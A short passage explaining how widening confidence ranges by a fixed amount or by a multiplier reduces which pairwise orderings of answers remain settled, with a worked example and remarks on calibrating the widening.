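Widening the ranges requires no new data. Extending every range by $\delta$ at both ends preserves a settled ordering only if the original gap was larger than $2\delta$. The four settled pairs in the example have gaps of 4 points (E over C), 2 points (A over C) and 1 point (E over B and B over C). With $\delta = 0.75$, only the first two remain settled, and with $\delta = 1.25$, only E over C does. Multiplying every width by 2.5, to correct for ranges drawn at 40% of the necessary width, also leaves only E over C settled.

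The right amount of widening is hard to know, because the published hit rates come from general-knowledge questions and vary with the wording. A developer could estimate it from the fact-checking test, separately for each type of answer. Even correctly calibrated 90% ranges miss the true value one time in ten, and widening them can guarantee that they contain it only if they cover the whole scale. Widening both ends equally doesn't move the midpoints, so midpoint regression would rank the answers as before.
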